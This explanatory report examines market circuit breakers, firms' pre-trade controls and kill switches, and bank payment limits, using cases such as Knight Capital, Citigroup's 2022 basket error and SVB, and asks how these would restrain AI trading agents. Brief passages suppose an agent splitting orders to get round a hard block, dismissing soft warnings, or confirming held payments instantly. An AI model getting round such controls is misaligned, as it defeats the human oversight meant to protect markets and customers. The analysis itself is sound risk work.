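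*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) identified how a circuit breaker can hasten selling before any halt. A trader who plans to sell in the afternoon, but fears that trading will halt first, sells immediately. If many traders do this, their sales push the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt. Because of this **magnet effect**, a breaker could trip on a day when the market would otherwise have steadied.

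A modest rise in early selling could decide whether a halt happens, as an invented example using the previous section's loop gain shows. Suppose the market is already down 4% and more bad news takes off another 1%. At a normal loop gain of 0.5, the extra fall doubles to 2% and the market settles at 6% down, short of the 7% threshold. If fear of a halt raises the loop gain to 0.8, the same news would eventually take off 5%, tripping the breaker on the way.

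*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how a breaker changes prices before it halts trading. The model has optimistic and pessimistic investors, and the optimists borrow to buy more shares. Nobody can sell during a halt, so the optimists sell as one approaches rather than risk carrying their debt into it. The pessimists buy, but pay only what they think the shares are worth. The price therefore starts to move towards the pessimists' view before trading stops, even if they own a small part of the market.

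In the model, volatility and trading volume both jump near the threshold, which makes the halt more likely. An earlier draft, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), also found that the mere presence of a breaker tends to lower share prices. The later version concludes that a breaker may leave investors as a whole better or worse off.

The design of the trigger may reduce the problem. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical study, finds that the magnet effect is weaker when a halt is triggered by volatility instead of a price level. Keeping the threshold secret might also stop traders from rushing to trade before prices reach it. However, Guillaumie and colleagues point out that buyers are more willing to prepare orders when they know how a halt will run, and they found no clear evidence on whether disclosure helps or harms.

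### What happened when prices crashed

One small stock market had circuit breakers during the October 1987 crash. *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993) reports that they reduced the initial loss and the imbalance between buy and sell orders at the next day's opening, but did not change where prices ended up. This roughly fits Greenwald and Stein's argument, since a halt can prevent prices from overshooting without raising the value of the shares.

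The US market-wide breaker tripped for the first time on 27 October 1997, when the Dow was down 350 points, or about 4.5%. Trading resumed after half an hour. The index then fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day.

According to the MWCB Working Group, the industry concluded that the two thresholds were too low and too close together. After the first halt, traders knew that another fairly small fall would stop them from trading until the next day, which may have added to the selling. SEC staff noted that the market had fallen by at least 4.5% on 11 earlier days since 1945, so a bad day had triggered the first halt, not a breakdown.

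In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip because its first threshold was then 10%, and even a 10% fall could not trigger a halt after 2:30 p.m.

A much smaller control, an automatic safeguard at CME, did trip at about 2:45 p.m. It stopped trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds after a rapid 5% fall. When trading resumed, the futures price steadied and then recovered. Five seconds is too short for most people to react to news, so the new buying probably came largely from automated traders and from people who already had orders in mind. This is the most encouraging precedent for very short halts, but it is a single case, and other changes in the market at that moment may have contributed to the recovery.

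The pause covered only the futures exchange. Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover, and some traded at one cent. About 14% of US securities fell by more than 10% from their 2:40 price. The exchanges responded by introducing single-share breakers and the present 7%, 13% and 20% thresholds. The price bands later replaced the single-share breakers.

On 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy sent US share prices sharply lower at the opening. The fall was smaller than the 7% needed to halt the whole market, but the circuit breakers for individual shares tripped repeatedly. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, about thirty times the daily average in 2025.

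Many of the paused securities were funds. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because professional traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other when the two differ. With some of those shares not yet trading and others paused, these traders could no longer work out what a fund was worth or protect themselves against a loss. Some stopped trading, and fund prices fell well below the value of their holdings. Although each pause followed the rules, together the pauses left traders without prices they needed to buy.

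Exchanges later changed how they reopen a share after a pause. If the reopening auction would produce a price too far from the last one, the exchange extends the auction to give more buyers time to arrive. The MWCB Working Group found that in March 2020, funds on exchanges that extended auctions this way were less likely to pause again after reopening than funds on exchanges that didn't.

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the market fell 5% in the early afternoon, reopened after the halt, and reached 7% within minutes. On 7 January both halts came in the first half hour, and investors could trade for only about 15 minutes all day. The authorities suspended the breaker that evening.

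China's circuit breaker "was clearly not a successful experiment," Hui Chen, who co-wrote *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, told MIT Sloan. Guillaumie and colleagues suggest that investors rushed to sell because they feared being locked in. The design resembled the American one of 1997, with a second threshold close to the first that closed the market for the day. After China's first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would trigger that closure. However, the market was already under stress, so some of the selling would have happened under any rule.

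The four US trading halts in March 2020, during the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, are the best test of the present system. Each time, the S&P 500 fell far enough to reach the 7% threshold but not the 13% threshold.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
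| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts worked as intended and calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges promptly halted more than 9,000 securities, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Quoted prices had been jumping unusually fast from second to second, but soon after each reopening this volatility fell to the level of other days in that turbulent spring. The combined volume of the reopening auctions and the morning's opening auctions matched that of a normal January opening.

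The same data support a more cautious reading, since the index fell further after every halt. Breakers also trip at extreme moments, when some calm is likely to follow anyway, and the review had no similar crashes without a halt to compare with these four. Exchanges and large trading firms were also judging a system they run and use. The evidence does show that the US can stop and restart its whole share market in an orderly way, and that a 15-minute halt did not keep buyers away for the rest of the day.

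#### Did the threshold attract prices?

The working group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, reasoning that the index passed through 7% after reopening and settled at various lower levels. But the magnet effect is about trading *before* a halt. The 7% halt could not happen twice in one day, so after reopening traders had no reason to rush to trade ahead of it.

The days with halts provide little evidence about a magnet effect, because the market approached the threshold slowly enough to observe only on 18 March. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, and on two other days it came within six minutes. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% without triggering a halt, which a strong magnet effect would have made less likely.

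Researchers disagree about how markets behaved just before the halts. A note from the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observes that prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the threshold. Researchers at WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, used detailed trading records and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and that selling pressure eased after them. But Chen and colleagues report that their data support the magnet effect their model predicts.

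The results in China and the US may both be consistent with the theory. Traders fear being locked in, and a 15-minute halt worries them less than being unable to trade overnight. After the first halt, the US market had to fall another 13 percentage points before it closed for the day, compared with two in China. If that difference explains the results, the US system has not been tested in a fall that approaches 20%, and the working group draws no conclusion about that case.

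#### Evidence from many small halts

Market-wide halts are too rare for good statistics, but halts in single securities are common. Guillaumie and colleagues studied single-security halts between April and December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 financial instruments on EU venues. Prices were significantly less volatile after a halt, and the halts did not impair the market's ability to find a new price. However, spreads widened, which made trading more expensive.

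The study also looked at shares that trade on several exchanges. When the main exchange halted a share, smaller exchanges often kept it open, but in the European data trading there dried up because investors chose to wait for the main exchange to set a price. Guillaumie and colleagues call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. As long as investors waited, a halt on one exchange worked almost like a halt on all of them. Subrahmanyam's theory, by contrast, suggests that traders who expect a halt will move to the exchanges that stay open.

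#### A crash with no common halt

Crypto markets show what can happen without such coordination. On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices fell steeply within hours. Many traders had borrowed to enlarge their bets. When such a bet loses too much, the exchange's software automatically closes it by selling, which can push the price down and force more sales. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion in positions forcibly closed in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. That figure is the size of the positions, not the money lost.

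Crypto exchanges had no shared index, common threshold or joint halt, and prices diverged between them. USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Some traders had pledged it as security for their loans, so a price drop on one exchange could force sales there that prices in the wider market did not justify.

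This is one of the closest real-world examples of many programs acting on similar rules, although the programs followed fixed formulas and were not AI agents making judgements. Nobody can say whether a common halt would have helped. It would have paused the forced sales, but traders with heavy debts would still have owed the money when it ended.

### Which assumptions hold for AI agents?

**Exchange circuit breakers assume there is a price to measure.** That holds for agents that trade listed shares, but not for deposits, because a customer who withdraws a pound from a troubled bank in time still gets a full pound. The breaker in the invented bank run therefore counted transfers instead.

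The assumption also weakens when agents stop quoting instead of selling. If the best offer to sell a US share moves above the upper band while the best offer to buy stays inside, the share enters a "straddle state". US shares and funds entered this state more than a million times in 2025. The home exchange may then declare a pause but doesn't have to. The US share bands would not apply to the corporate-bond dealers in the earlier FMSB example, whose agents withdraw their quotes together.

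**Participants use the pause to think.** Halts have become much shorter as markets have sped up. The first US breaker stopped trading for one or two hours. The exchanges cut this to 30 and 60 minutes in 1996, citing better technology for handling large order imbalances, and to 15 minutes in 2012. An agent built on a language model needs even less time, because it can reread the news and reconsider its position in seconds.

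More time to think helps agents only if they have something new to consider. If they sold because of a false headline and still see it when trading reopens, they may sell again. People would then have to do the useful work during the halt, such as correcting the headline, changing an agent's instructions or finding money to buy with. An effective halt must last long enough for them to do this, however fast the agents are.

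The five-second pause of 2010 suggests an exception when agents are selling only because the price is falling. A few seconds without trades may be enough to interrupt the loop of falling prices and further selling, and to let automated buyers in. A breaker designed for this kind of selling could therefore be much shorter than one designed for selling caused by a false report.

Fast agents could also strengthen the magnet effect. The investors in Chen and colleagues' model continuously calculate the probability of a halt and adjust their holdings to match. Few people trade like that, which may be one reason the evidence from human markets is mixed. An agent that knows the published thresholds could come much closer to trading this way. This is an inference from the theory, and it cannot be tested with the March 2020 data.

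**The halt covers one venue or a coordinated set.** The US system meets this condition for shares and options because every exchange has the same rule and receives the same messages. Stopping futures trading took a telephone call and a minute, during which agents could have placed thousands of orders. European halts relied partly on investors being willing to wait for the main exchange. An agent told to reduce risk immediately might sell wherever it still could.

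An agent may also control assets that no exchange's rules cover. An agent that manages a company's cash might hold shares, crypto tokens and deposits at several banks. If a 7% fall halts US shares at two in the afternoon, it can still sell the tokens and move the deposits.

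## What do trading firms' own limits and kill switches add?

An exchange's circuit breaker acts after prices have moved, and only on the assets that trade on that exchange. A trading firm can act earlier, using **pre-trade controls** that check each order and can block it before it reaches the market. It can also apply one set of limits to everything its agents trade. US law has required pre-trade controls since 2011 and EU law since 2018, so there are past failures to learn from.

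### The checks between a program and the market

Suppose an agent is meant to sell $50,000 of stock at $25 a share. It should enter 2,000 shares, but it enters 50,000 as the number of shares, so the order is worth $1.25 million. The table lists the usual checks, with invented limits for the agent's firm.

| Control | Invented limit | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | No sale below $23.75 | A price with a misplaced decimal point |
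| Maximum order size and value | 20,000 shares or $500,000 | A quantity that is far too large |
| Position limit | $1 million in any one share, counting open orders | Many small orders that add up |
| Credit limit | $5 million owed across all shares | Purchases that the buyer may be unable to pay for |
| Message throttle | 100 new, changed or cancelled orders a second | A program that floods the exchange |
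| Repeated-execution limit | A strategy switches off after 10 runs, until a named employee turns it back on | A program stuck in a loop |
| Kill function | Cancels every open order at once | Faults that the other checks missed |

The maximum order size stops the mistaken order. If the agent sent the correct 2,000-share order 25 times, each order would pass that check, and the firm would need the position limit or the repeated-execution limit to stop the series. The kill function cancels orders that have not yet traded, but it does not reverse trades already made.

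A trading firm usually runs all of these checks itself. If its orders go through a broker, the broker also checks them against its own limits, partly because the broker may have to pay if the firm can't. The exchange then applies a third set of checks. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to cap the orders each member sends per second and to run their own pre-trade controls, alongside their volatility halts.

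The checks need to run outside the program they control, because a faulty program may not detect its own fault. If the agent in the example has mistaken 50,000 shares for $50,000 of shares, it may repeat the error when asked to confirm the value. A separate check reads the order that the exchange would receive and multiplies 50,000 shares by $25 to get $1.25 million. The program must also be unable to change the limit or send orders by another route.

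### What the law requires

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue. Under the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), a broker's controls must block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold, orders with a clearly wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive" control, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

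According to the National Law Review, SEC staff said in 2014 that brokers could use risk tools from independent vendors. A broker could also delegate certain regulatory checks to a client that was itself a broker, but only if the client was better placed to run them and was not trading for its own account.

The EU's equivalent is more detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, usually called RTS 6, sets technical standards under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets. It requires price collars, maximum order sizes and values, and limits on messages and repeated executions. A firm may let a blocked order through only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk team has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. The UK kept a version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU.

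A firm must test a trading algorithm outside its live systems and show that it keeps working in stressed markets. Before deploying it, the firm must also limit how many securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the venues it uses. Every year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the past six months.

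Both the trader responsible for an algorithm and an independent risk team must monitor the algorithm in real time. Alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event that triggers them.

A firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its open orders on every venue. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, so that it can stop one without stopping the rest. It must have plans for shutting down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market.

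Under both rules, each firm chooses its own maximum order size or position limit. Two well-documented failures show that a firm can have many controls and still choose these limits badly.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it traded by mistake for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

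Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router had a counter that stopped it once a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003, moved the counter elsewhere in the code in 2005, and did not retest the function without it. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software used the same internal signal that had once switched on the old function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server with that signal, the old function ran without a counter to stop it once an order was complete.

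The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares, or roughly 19,000 trades per order at about 100 shares each. A maximum order size could not have caught this, because each trade was small. In 37 stocks, Knight did over half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own.

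Knight had checks against mistaken orders, but they ran before orders reached the router, where the fault was. No control compared the shares leaving the router with the shares customers had ordered. That comparison would have caught the error as soon as the router overfilled the first order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

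The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million position limit. At an even rate, the positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, so a limit that blocked further orders might have stopped the router almost at once. But Knight had not connected the limit to order entry, so exceeding it did not block any orders. Senior staff could see the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limit or raise an alert, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

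The first warnings had come at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system started e-mailing staff about an error that referred to the old function. It sent 97 e-mails, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router kept running. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight should have given its technicians clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without such guidance, people may keep looking for the cause while losses grow. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

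Knight had also missed an earlier chance to fix its controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading arm had many more working controls, and they stopped about 94% of a mistaken order by value. The trader cancelled most of the rest by hand, but the sales Citigroup had already made coincided with a sharp fall in European share prices.

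According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so the basket came to $444 billion across 349 stocks.

The trader then checked the basket's value in a field that should have revealed the mistake. But a data feed was down and the software had replaced the missing index price with −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like a correct $58 million sale.

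| Stage | Stopped | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The basket as entered | – | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order-entry system | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Checks on entry to the trading algorithm | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspensions while the algorithm was selling | $163 billion | $26 billion |
| The trader cancels at 9:10 a.m. | $24.6 billion | $1.4 billion sold |

A **hard block** is a limit that the trader cannot override, while a **soft block** is a warning that the trader can dismiss. Citigroup's hard blocks limited each stock in the basket to $2 billion or 200 million shares. They removed 58 stocks, but most of the others passed because the basket averaged about $1.3 billion per stock. A $2 billion limit on each of 349 stocks would in principle allow a basket of almost $700 billion.

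The main missing parameter was a hard limit on the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but the bank had never introduced it in London. London had only a soft limit of $100 million on the basket. Because of the missing data, the warning from that soft limit did not show the basket's value, only a message that the system could not find it.

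This warning was one of 711 in a pop-up window that displayed 18 lines at a time. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings without scrolling through them. A final confirmation box then showed the correct value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The algorithm began selling at 8:56 a.m. in small pieces, as it would for any order meant to last all day. Another control was meant to suspend selling of a stock if its price moved more than a set percentage from where it was when the order began. Citigroup had widened this threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA also mentions 226 suspensions for excessive message rates, which suggests that the message throttle slowed the basket much more than the price check did.

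Human monitoring helped little. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another monitoring team's software filtered out all but eight of those alerts, and the team sent its first e-mail 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket. The trader found the mistake by noticing an unexpected position on a risk screen, and needed several attempts to cancel the basket.

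Within five minutes of the first sale, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, fined it a further £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, PRA, 2024).

Within two weeks Citigroup had added a $4 billion hard limit on baskets in London, cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price threshold to 5%. The basket limit would have stopped the $444 billion mistake. But the limit is almost three times the $1.4 billion that Citigroup sold that morning, so the speed of selling matters as well as the total. A $3.9 billion basket may do little harm if sold over a full day but could do a great deal if sold in 15 minutes.

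### Do these rules cover AI?

The EU's algorithmic trading rules, in MiFID II and RTS 6, apply if an AI decides any part of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) acknowledges that neither mentions AI specifically but applies their requirements to it. The briefing is non-binding guidance. In the UK, the FCA's August 2025 review of algorithmic trading controls introduced no new rules and held firms to the existing standards, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys.

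ESMA says that the rules still apply to a system when a person approves each order. An AI that only suggests a trade is exempt, provided that no algorithm then carries it out. Many of the agents in the UK survey described earlier would probably be exempt, because people acted on their recommendations.

For AI that does trade, ESMA expects firms to consider the full range of signals it might produce when they set their limits. The technologies it names include generative AI and reinforcement learning (Q-learning is one type). Retraining a model is a reason to test it again. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments could add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

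A firm that buys its algorithm from a vendor remains responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the vendor's consent. This matters for rented AI agents, because a firm lacks its own kill switch if it has to call the vendor to stop an agent.

ESMA advises firms to check the running total of small orders against the original order, a check that Knight lacked. It also recommends that traders have to take an active step, such as retyping the order, to dismiss a soft block, which might have helped at Citigroup.

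That recommendation would do little if the trader were an AI agent. A person who has to retype an order may notice an extra zero, but an agent can complete the form in a fraction of a second and repeat its mistake. If an agent has permission to dismiss soft blocks, effectively only hard blocks restrain it. Firms could instead send an agent's soft warnings to a person, though 711 warnings at once would probably overwhelm that person too.

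An agent might also respond to a hard block by splitting the order into smaller pieces. It might do this without intending to evade the rules, since splitting large orders is normal practice and an agent told to complete a sale may try other ways to complete it. ESMA says that traders should not be able to get around a hard block this way. To prevent this, the check has to add up related orders over time.

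ESMA is less strict about keeping controls separate from the program, and suggests building hard limits into the algorithm's own code where possible. EU law requires separation only between a broker's controls and its client's. Building limits into the code may be reasonable for conventional software, which can reject an oversized order every time. Treating a limit in a language model's written instructions as equivalent would be risky, because the model may apply it incorrectly or not at all.

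### A thousand firms within their limits

Suppose a thousand firms each run an AI agent, and all the agents read the same false headline about European banks. Each agent sells $1.4 million of European shares over the next 14 minutes. Together they sell $1.4 billion, as much as Citigroup sold in the same length of time, and prices might fall about as far.

An order of that size would not have triggered any of Citigroup's limits. Even the soft warning for a single stock started at $50 million, about 36 times as much as each firm sells here. No program is in a loop, and each firm sells what its agent intended to sell. One trader at Citigroup could find the mistake and cancel the rest of the basket, but here no single firm has made an obvious mistake, and a firm that uses its kill switch stops only a thousandth of the selling.

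The annual stress test would not close this gap, because it doubles only the firm's own volume. A firm can also test its agent by replaying a past crash, but the recorded traders won't react to what the agent does.

A broker can see more sales than any one of its customers can, and if all thousand firms used the same broker, it could add up their sales. But the US rule's financial thresholds apply to credit and capital, and a customer who sells shares it already owns hardly adds to what it owes. All thousand customers could therefore sell without any of them approaching a credit limit. The broker could choose to count agents' sales across its customers, but the thresholds do not require it to limit that total.

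The price-move check is a partial exception, because it responds to the market price, which everyone's orders affect. If each of the thousand firms suspended its sales of any stock that had fallen 5% since its order began, most of the selling would stop at about the same point without coordination. At Citigroup, a suspended order stayed suspended until staff released it. If the other firms did the same, they would probably restart at different times, which is safer than a cooldown that ends for everyone at once.

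However, firms that quote prices to other traders also use automatic limits. If a 5% fall led them to withdraw their offers to buy, buyers would leave the market at the same time as the sellers. Whether prices then steadied would depend on who still had orders in the market, which no firm can see from its own controls.

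## How do banks and payment systems slow or stop money?

Deposits have no market price to watch, so banks and payment systems check amounts, counts, timing and identity. Most of these controls exist to stop fraud, so they are poorly suited to stopping a thousand agents whose owners want their money moved.

### Limits, checks and waiting periods

The simplest controls cap the value or number of payments. Under the EU's 2018 standards on customer authentication, a customer can tap a card for up to €50 without a PIN, but the bank must ask for one after a run of such payments reaches either €150 in total or five payments, depending on which limit the bank has chosen. The rule works as a rate limit that only the customer can reset, by authenticating.

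A **velocity check** compares the speed of withdrawals with a threshold or with the customer's usual behaviour. Under an unusually explicit rule in Singapore, if an account holds at least S$50,000 and more than half of it is leaving within 24 hours, the bank must hold the payment for at least 24 hours or block it until the customer confirms it. The rule is part of the Monetary Authority of Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which makes banks bear the losses from certain scams if they neglect their duties.

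The same framework sets a 12-hour **waiting period** after a customer activates a new digital security token (the software on a phone that approves payments). During that time, the bank must block high-risk steps such as adding a payee or raising a payment limit. This delays a thief who has just taken over an account and gives the real customer time to notice an alert.

UK banks may also **hold a suspicious payment**. A payment must normally reach the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations have let the sender's bank take up to three more business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and pay any interest or charges that result.

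| Control | Threshold or length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| EU contactless cards | €50 a payment; then €150 in total or five payments | The customer authenticates |
| EU online card payments | €30 a payment; then €100 in total or five payments | The customer authenticates |
| Singapore, new security token | 12 hours without high-risk steps | Time |
| Singapore, account draining fast | Over half of a balance of S$50,000 or more in 24 hours | The customer confirms, or at least 24 hours pass |
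| UK, suspected fraud | Up to 72 extra hours | The bank finishes its checks |

Companies usually add **dual approval**, in which one employee prepares a payment and another releases it. The second person helps only if they might reach a different conclusion. If two agents built on the same model fill these roles, both may believe a false report, for the same reasons that Kohli's count of independent decision-makers was low.

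These controls would do less to slow the invented bank run than you might expect from their number. The companies are moving money to accounts they already hold elsewhere, so waiting periods for new payees would not apply. The UK hold requires a suspicion of fraud, and an agent carrying out its treasurer's wishes is not committing fraud. The hold would be much more suitable if an attacker had tampered with the agents.

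Singapore's velocity check would have the largest effect, although it protects consumers, not large companies. If each agent sent £1 million a minute from a balance of £5 million, its third transfer would take the outflow past half the balance. The bank would hold that transfer, and across all the agents, £3 billion of the £5 billion would stay in the accounts until the next day. But the customer can release a held payment by confirming it, and an agent that can answer the bank's confirmation message would do so in seconds.

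### Limits between banks

When customers send money through the UK's Faster Payments system, the recipient gets it within seconds, but the banks settle what they owe each other only at set times on working days. Between settlements, each bank has a cap on the net amount it can owe, which it backs with cash at the Bank of England. The system will not process a payment that would take a bank over its cap.

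The cap limits the total that leaves the bank, whichever customers or agents send it, and it works without a trigger that detects panic. Suppose the bank in the example has a cap of £1 billion. The first minute of transfers would use all of it, and the other £4 billion could not leave by that route until the bank settled or raised its cap.

The cap protects the other banks from a default, but it is a crude defence for the bank itself. It would block the payroll at ten past ten along with everything else, and customers whose payments failed might take the failure as proof that the report was true. Their agents could also switch to CHAPS, the UK's system for large payments, which has no upper limit on a single payment and settles each one separately in central-bank money. A bank's CHAPS payments are limited by the cash it has available. In T2, the euro area's equivalent, a bank can choose to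 cap the net amount it sends to any one other bank.

### Gates on investment funds

An investment fund that promises quick withdrawals may hold assets that take weeks to sell. A **gate** lets the fund suspend or ration withdrawals so that it does not have to sell those assets cheaply. But investors who leave before the gate closes get all their money, while those who wait may get nothing for some time. Anyone who thinks the gate might close therefore has a reason to leave now, even if the fund is sound, which is the same magnet effect that trading halts can produce.

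US money market funds invest in short-term debt, and companies use them much like bank accounts. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2014, certain funds could stop withdrawals for up to ten business days, or charge a fee on them, once the assets they could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of the total. The funds published that percentage every day.

Suppose a fund has $100 million, including $40 million in these liquid assets. If it pays departing investors from the liquid part, withdrawals of $14.3 million would leave $25.7 million in liquid assets out of a total of $85.7 million, or 30%. An investor could therefore work out that the gate might close after about a seventh of the money had gone, and try to withdraw before then.

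Over two weeks in March 2020, investors withdrew about 30% of the money in the main group of these funds open to institutions. No fund closed its gate, but the possibility that one might seems to have added to the rush. Researchers found that money left faster from funds closer to the 30% line, though fear of the pandemic would have caused large withdrawals under any rule.

The SEC removed the gates in 2023 and stopped tying fees to the 30% line. It raised the required share of assets available within a week from 30% to 50%. It also introduced a fee for institutional funds on days when net withdrawals exceed 5% of the fund, unless the cost of meeting them is negligible. Everyone who withdraws that day pays the fee, so an agent can't avoid it by withdrawing earlier in the day. An agent that correctly predicts the fee can still withdraw the day before.

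Gates remain common in funds that hold loans to private companies, because those loans are much harder to sell. *Look! A (Shadow) Bank Run!* (2026), a personal blog quoting a news report, describes a $15 billion fund run by the asset manager Apollo. Investors asked to withdraw 17% of its value in the second quarter of 2026, and Apollo restricted the payments. Such funds typically pay out up to 5% a quarter. With a 5% cap, someone who asked for $100,000 would receive about $29,000. An investor who foresaw this and wanted $29,000 would ask for $100,000, a calculation an AI agent could easily make. A cap shared out in proportion to requests can therefore inflate the requests.

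US banks can demand seven days' notice of a withdrawal from a savings account, and federal rules define a savings account partly by this right. Banks almost never use it, presumably because the first bank to do so would signal that it was short of cash.

### Silicon Valley Bank

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) said it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and needed new capital. The next day its customers withdrew $42 billion (Datos Insights, *The Coming Epistemological Crisis Will Test Banking's Trust Infrastructure*), about a quarter of all its deposits. The bank expected customers to request another $100 billion on 10 March, but regulators closed it that morning.

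Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail, lost $16.7 billion, or about 9% of its deposits, over ten days in September 2008. Continental Illinois lost roughly 30% of its deposits in about ten days in 1984, which was considered astonishingly fast, but SVB lost nearly as large a share in one day.

The similarity of SVB's customers also helps explain the speed of the run, which is often blamed on phones and social media. Many were technology start-ups with the same venture-capital investors, some of whom told all their companies to withdraw their money. About 94% of the deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, so nearly every customer could lose money. Thousands of business customers were perhaps acting on only a few dozen independent opinions, and agents built on a handful of models might create the same situation at many banks.

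The run also included an accidental cooldown when the main US system for large payments closed for the evening. SVB had the night to borrow from the Federal Reserve, but it could not get enough collateral to the Fed in time. The pause also did not change customers' minds, because the losses were real and there was no better news by morning. A longer pause might have helped SVB borrow, but it would not have made the bank financially sound.

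Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026 that agents could turn a withdrawal of deposits into a run that unfolds in minutes, faster than banks can manage their cash or regulators can step in, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). His warning included legitimate agents, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Danielsson (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, that a convincing fake video of a failing bank could start a run before anyone can check it.

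### Could agents drain deposits in search of better rates?

Agents might also move deposits when nobody is afraid. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, argued this on 27 September 2026 in his essay *Is an agentic bank run coming?*. World Journal's *AI幫你自動搬錢賺高利息 新型「銀行擠兌」要來了* reports that he warned that agents such as Meta's assistant Muse might soon move money from checking accounts paying 0.1% a year to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, that would raise a year's interest from $10 to as much as $500. If every household did this, banks would lose much of the low-interest deposits they lend out.

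JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). Paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings. A bank that paid this interest to keep its deposits would earn less but avoid a run.

Something like this has already happened without agents. In about a year from April 2022, as US interest rates were starting to rise, customers took $860 billion out of US banks, probably to put it in money market funds. Two-thirds of it left before SVB failed, according to research by Koont, Santos and Zingales summarised in Patria.cz's *Banky už nejsou, co bývaly*. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* notes that users in China had moved $268 billion into the money market fund Yu'e Bao by 2017. Both outflows were large but slow enough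 for most banks to adjust.

Agents might change how quickly deposits leave a bank. Suppose a bank has a million customers with $10,000 each, and a fifth of them let an agent move all but $2,000. The bank loses $1.6 billion in deposits. Spread over a year, that is about $31 million a week, and the bank can replace it or raise its rates. If a rival announces a better rate at 9:00 a.m. and all the agents check rates on the hour, the bank may have to find the whole $1.6 billion by 9:01. Slok's essay is about the size of the loss, but a circuit breaker would be useful only if the money left suddenly.

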